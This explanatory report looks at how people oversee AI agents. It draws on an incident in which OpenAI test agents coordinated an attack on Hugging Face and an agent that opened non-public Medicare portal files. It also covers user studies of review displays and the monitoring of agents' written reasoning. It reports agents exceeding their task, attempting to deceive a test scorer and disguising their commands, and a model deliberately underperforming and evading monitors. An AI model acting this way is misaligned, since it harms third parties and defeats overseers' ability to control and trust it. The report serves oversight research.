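| 27 June | A security alert about activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | An outage, and an unauthorized user on the server | Responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. |
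| 11–13 July | The agents' messages and transcripts of the attack | OpenAI did not detect the attack. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders traced it to the tests but saw no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection. |

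On 27 June the responders knew what was happening and which test was causing it, but misjudged what it could lead to, a failure at the third of Endsley's levels. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board, which other staff had found weeks before. A better screen for the people watching the agents would not have fixed that, because one team needed to tell another what it had found.

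Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

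Nobody could have kept up by reading everything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. That is nearly ten posts a minute, and reading them at ten seconds each would take a person more than 190 hours, not counting the much longer transcripts. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had to rely on what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of its own analysis.

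The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check its claims, so outsiders would find it hard to reconcile the two statements.

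Even with the transcripts, the investigators disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the test answers, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents therefore misunderstood the test, and OpenAI's staff also misunderstood the agents.

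A display listing agents that had been stuck for a long time might have pointed staff to the right transcripts, although this is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

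### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal contains no individual records.

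OpenAI noticed the incident in August, when it searched its past training and test runs for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement and Guardian reports, dates the discovery to mid-August. OpenAI therefore had a record of the incident for about eight weeks before checking it for misbehaviour.

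OpenAI took almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and staff there read the message the next day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the agency told the government's cyber security centre on 15 September. OpenAI attributed its delay to checking the facts, and has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

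The agent's answer may have looked ordinary. A supervisor who checked only whether the spending figures were right would have had no reason to ask where they came from.

### Checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. The study used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, periodic summaries and screenshots. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

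In the first study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or had technical problems, the person and agent together made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of 12 calculations of whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. In six cases, the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the basket, although the browser showed two.

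Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three summaries with 12 people, eight of them from the first study. Each person judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
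| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the checklist but also took the longest. Each type of summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page.

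For the last study, the researchers built the checklist and assumptions into the full record. Clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it, and an icon showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

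| Measure | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more mistakes with the new display. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, but only because they accepted two more correct answers, much as in the Western Australian experiments with vehicles. More worryingly, people who missed a mistake were more confident with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because of the green check marks, which repeated the agent's own account. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display ticked it.

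The time saving is less certain than the paper's abstract implies. The 95 percent interval runs from a large saving to a slight loss, as expected with 12 participants. Participants could also redo the task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not do this in everyday use.

A checklist of this kind would have been little help with the Medicare incident, because it shows whether an answer meets the user's requirements, and the user probably hadn't thought to require the agent to stay out of non-public files. To catch both kinds of problem, a display has to cover what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it was asked to find.

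### Editable plans and approval requests

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four ways of supervising an agent: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes what these developers do as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

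An editable plan gives the user and the agent a shared understanding at the start. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and others in which taking part in planning did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately. Many choices also arise only after work begins. No one reviewing the aquarium plan could have known that the agent would fail to find a price and make one up. When Magentic-UI revised its plan, three participants wanted a clearer view of what had changed, which a change log would provide.

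The agent can also stop to ask clarifying questions. Six participants liked these questions or wanted more of them, and two asked for them to be grouped into one interruption. Questions about every small choice would be exhausting, though, and designers still have to decide which choices the agent should ask about.

Approval requests make the agent wait for permission before it acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a design framework with no user trial, recommends them when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. For low-risk browsing, it suggests keeping a log and checking afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites earlier work in which users preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

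An approval request has the same weakness as the yes-or-no question about the school bus. The person returns from other work and has to judge one step without having seen the steps before it. Four of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of whether they are paying attention. Suppose that 98 of every 100 requests are harmless. A careful user rejects the two dangerous ones and a careless user approves all 100, so their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. To tell them apart, a developer would have to track responses to dangerous requests separately, or plant harmless imitations of those requests and see how many each user rejects.

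*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. This suggests that a good approval rule may work mainly by reducing how many mistakes people have to catch.

People cannot approve each step when thousands of agents are running at once. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and either blocks them or refers them to the user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without this mode. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

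### What carries over from vehicles

Designers of agent software often rely on ideas from vehicle supervision. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), for example, cites Endsley and Kiris to justify testing whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent did not show its user. These ideas are sensible, but experimental support for applying them to software agents is uneven.

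| Finding from vehicle supervision | Evidence with software agents |
|---|---|
| A fuller display can help people accept good work without helping them catch mistakes. | Tested: the same pattern, with 12 people |
| A general sign of confidence does not improve people's judgement. | Partly tested: check marks may have raised confidence, but other features changed too |
| Stating the agent's assumptions helps people catch errors. | Partly tested: the best of three summaries, but no gain in the final study |
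| Passive monitoring reduces awareness. | Suggestive: four engineers grew less engaged as a task went on |
| Each additional agent makes supervision harder. | Assumed: people ran three tasks at once, but nobody compared this with running one |
| A list of changes speeds recovery after an interruption. | Assumed: users asked for one |
| People with higher SA scores perform better. | Assumed: the Magentic-UI studies did not use SA probes |

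The last two Magentic-UI studies also leave out long work, since people took only a few minutes to review one finished answer. Someone who has left an agent running for eight hours has far more to read and may not remember exactly what they requested. In the first study, people changed their minds about what counted as a good result even within an hour, so the agent's understanding of the goal can go out of date, as can the user's understanding of the agent.

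### Written reasoning as a window on the agent

A language model's written reasoning has no close equivalent in vehicles. The language model produces this reasoning anyway, and it seems to supply the second level of the Army's SAT model. It was very revealing in the Hugging Face attack. METR quotes agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task before they joined in. OpenAI likewise found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer.

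OpenAI had software that monitored written reasoning, but had used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible given how open the reasoning was, but OpenAI made the claim once it knew what to look for. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

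Whether that rule lasts will depend on the number of false alarms. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000 and a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent, staff would have 200 false alarms to investigate, or 100 hours of work at half an hour each. Under that workload, staff might start dismissing alerts without investigating them properly.

Ordinary users are unlikely to read the reasoning closely themselves. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped it or gave up reading because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned a person from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

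A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it reveals misbehaviour less reliably. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

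OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol; Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

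Better behaviour may not make up for lower monitorability. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 10 out of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches nine, while the new model misbehaves in five out of 10,000 and the monitor catches three. Misbehaviour has halved, but undetected misbehaviour has doubled from one run to two. Similarly, if the software that raised the flags relied on the written reasoning, the number of flags could have dropped partly because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see.

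Operators may become less able to monitor agents by reading their reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, a design that can run the same layers of a model repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

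OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The action log is the obvious place to start, provided the agent cannot alter it. Such a log would record an agent opening a non-public file on a government portal even if the agent left this out of its reasoning, but a person or program would have to be checking for such access at the time.
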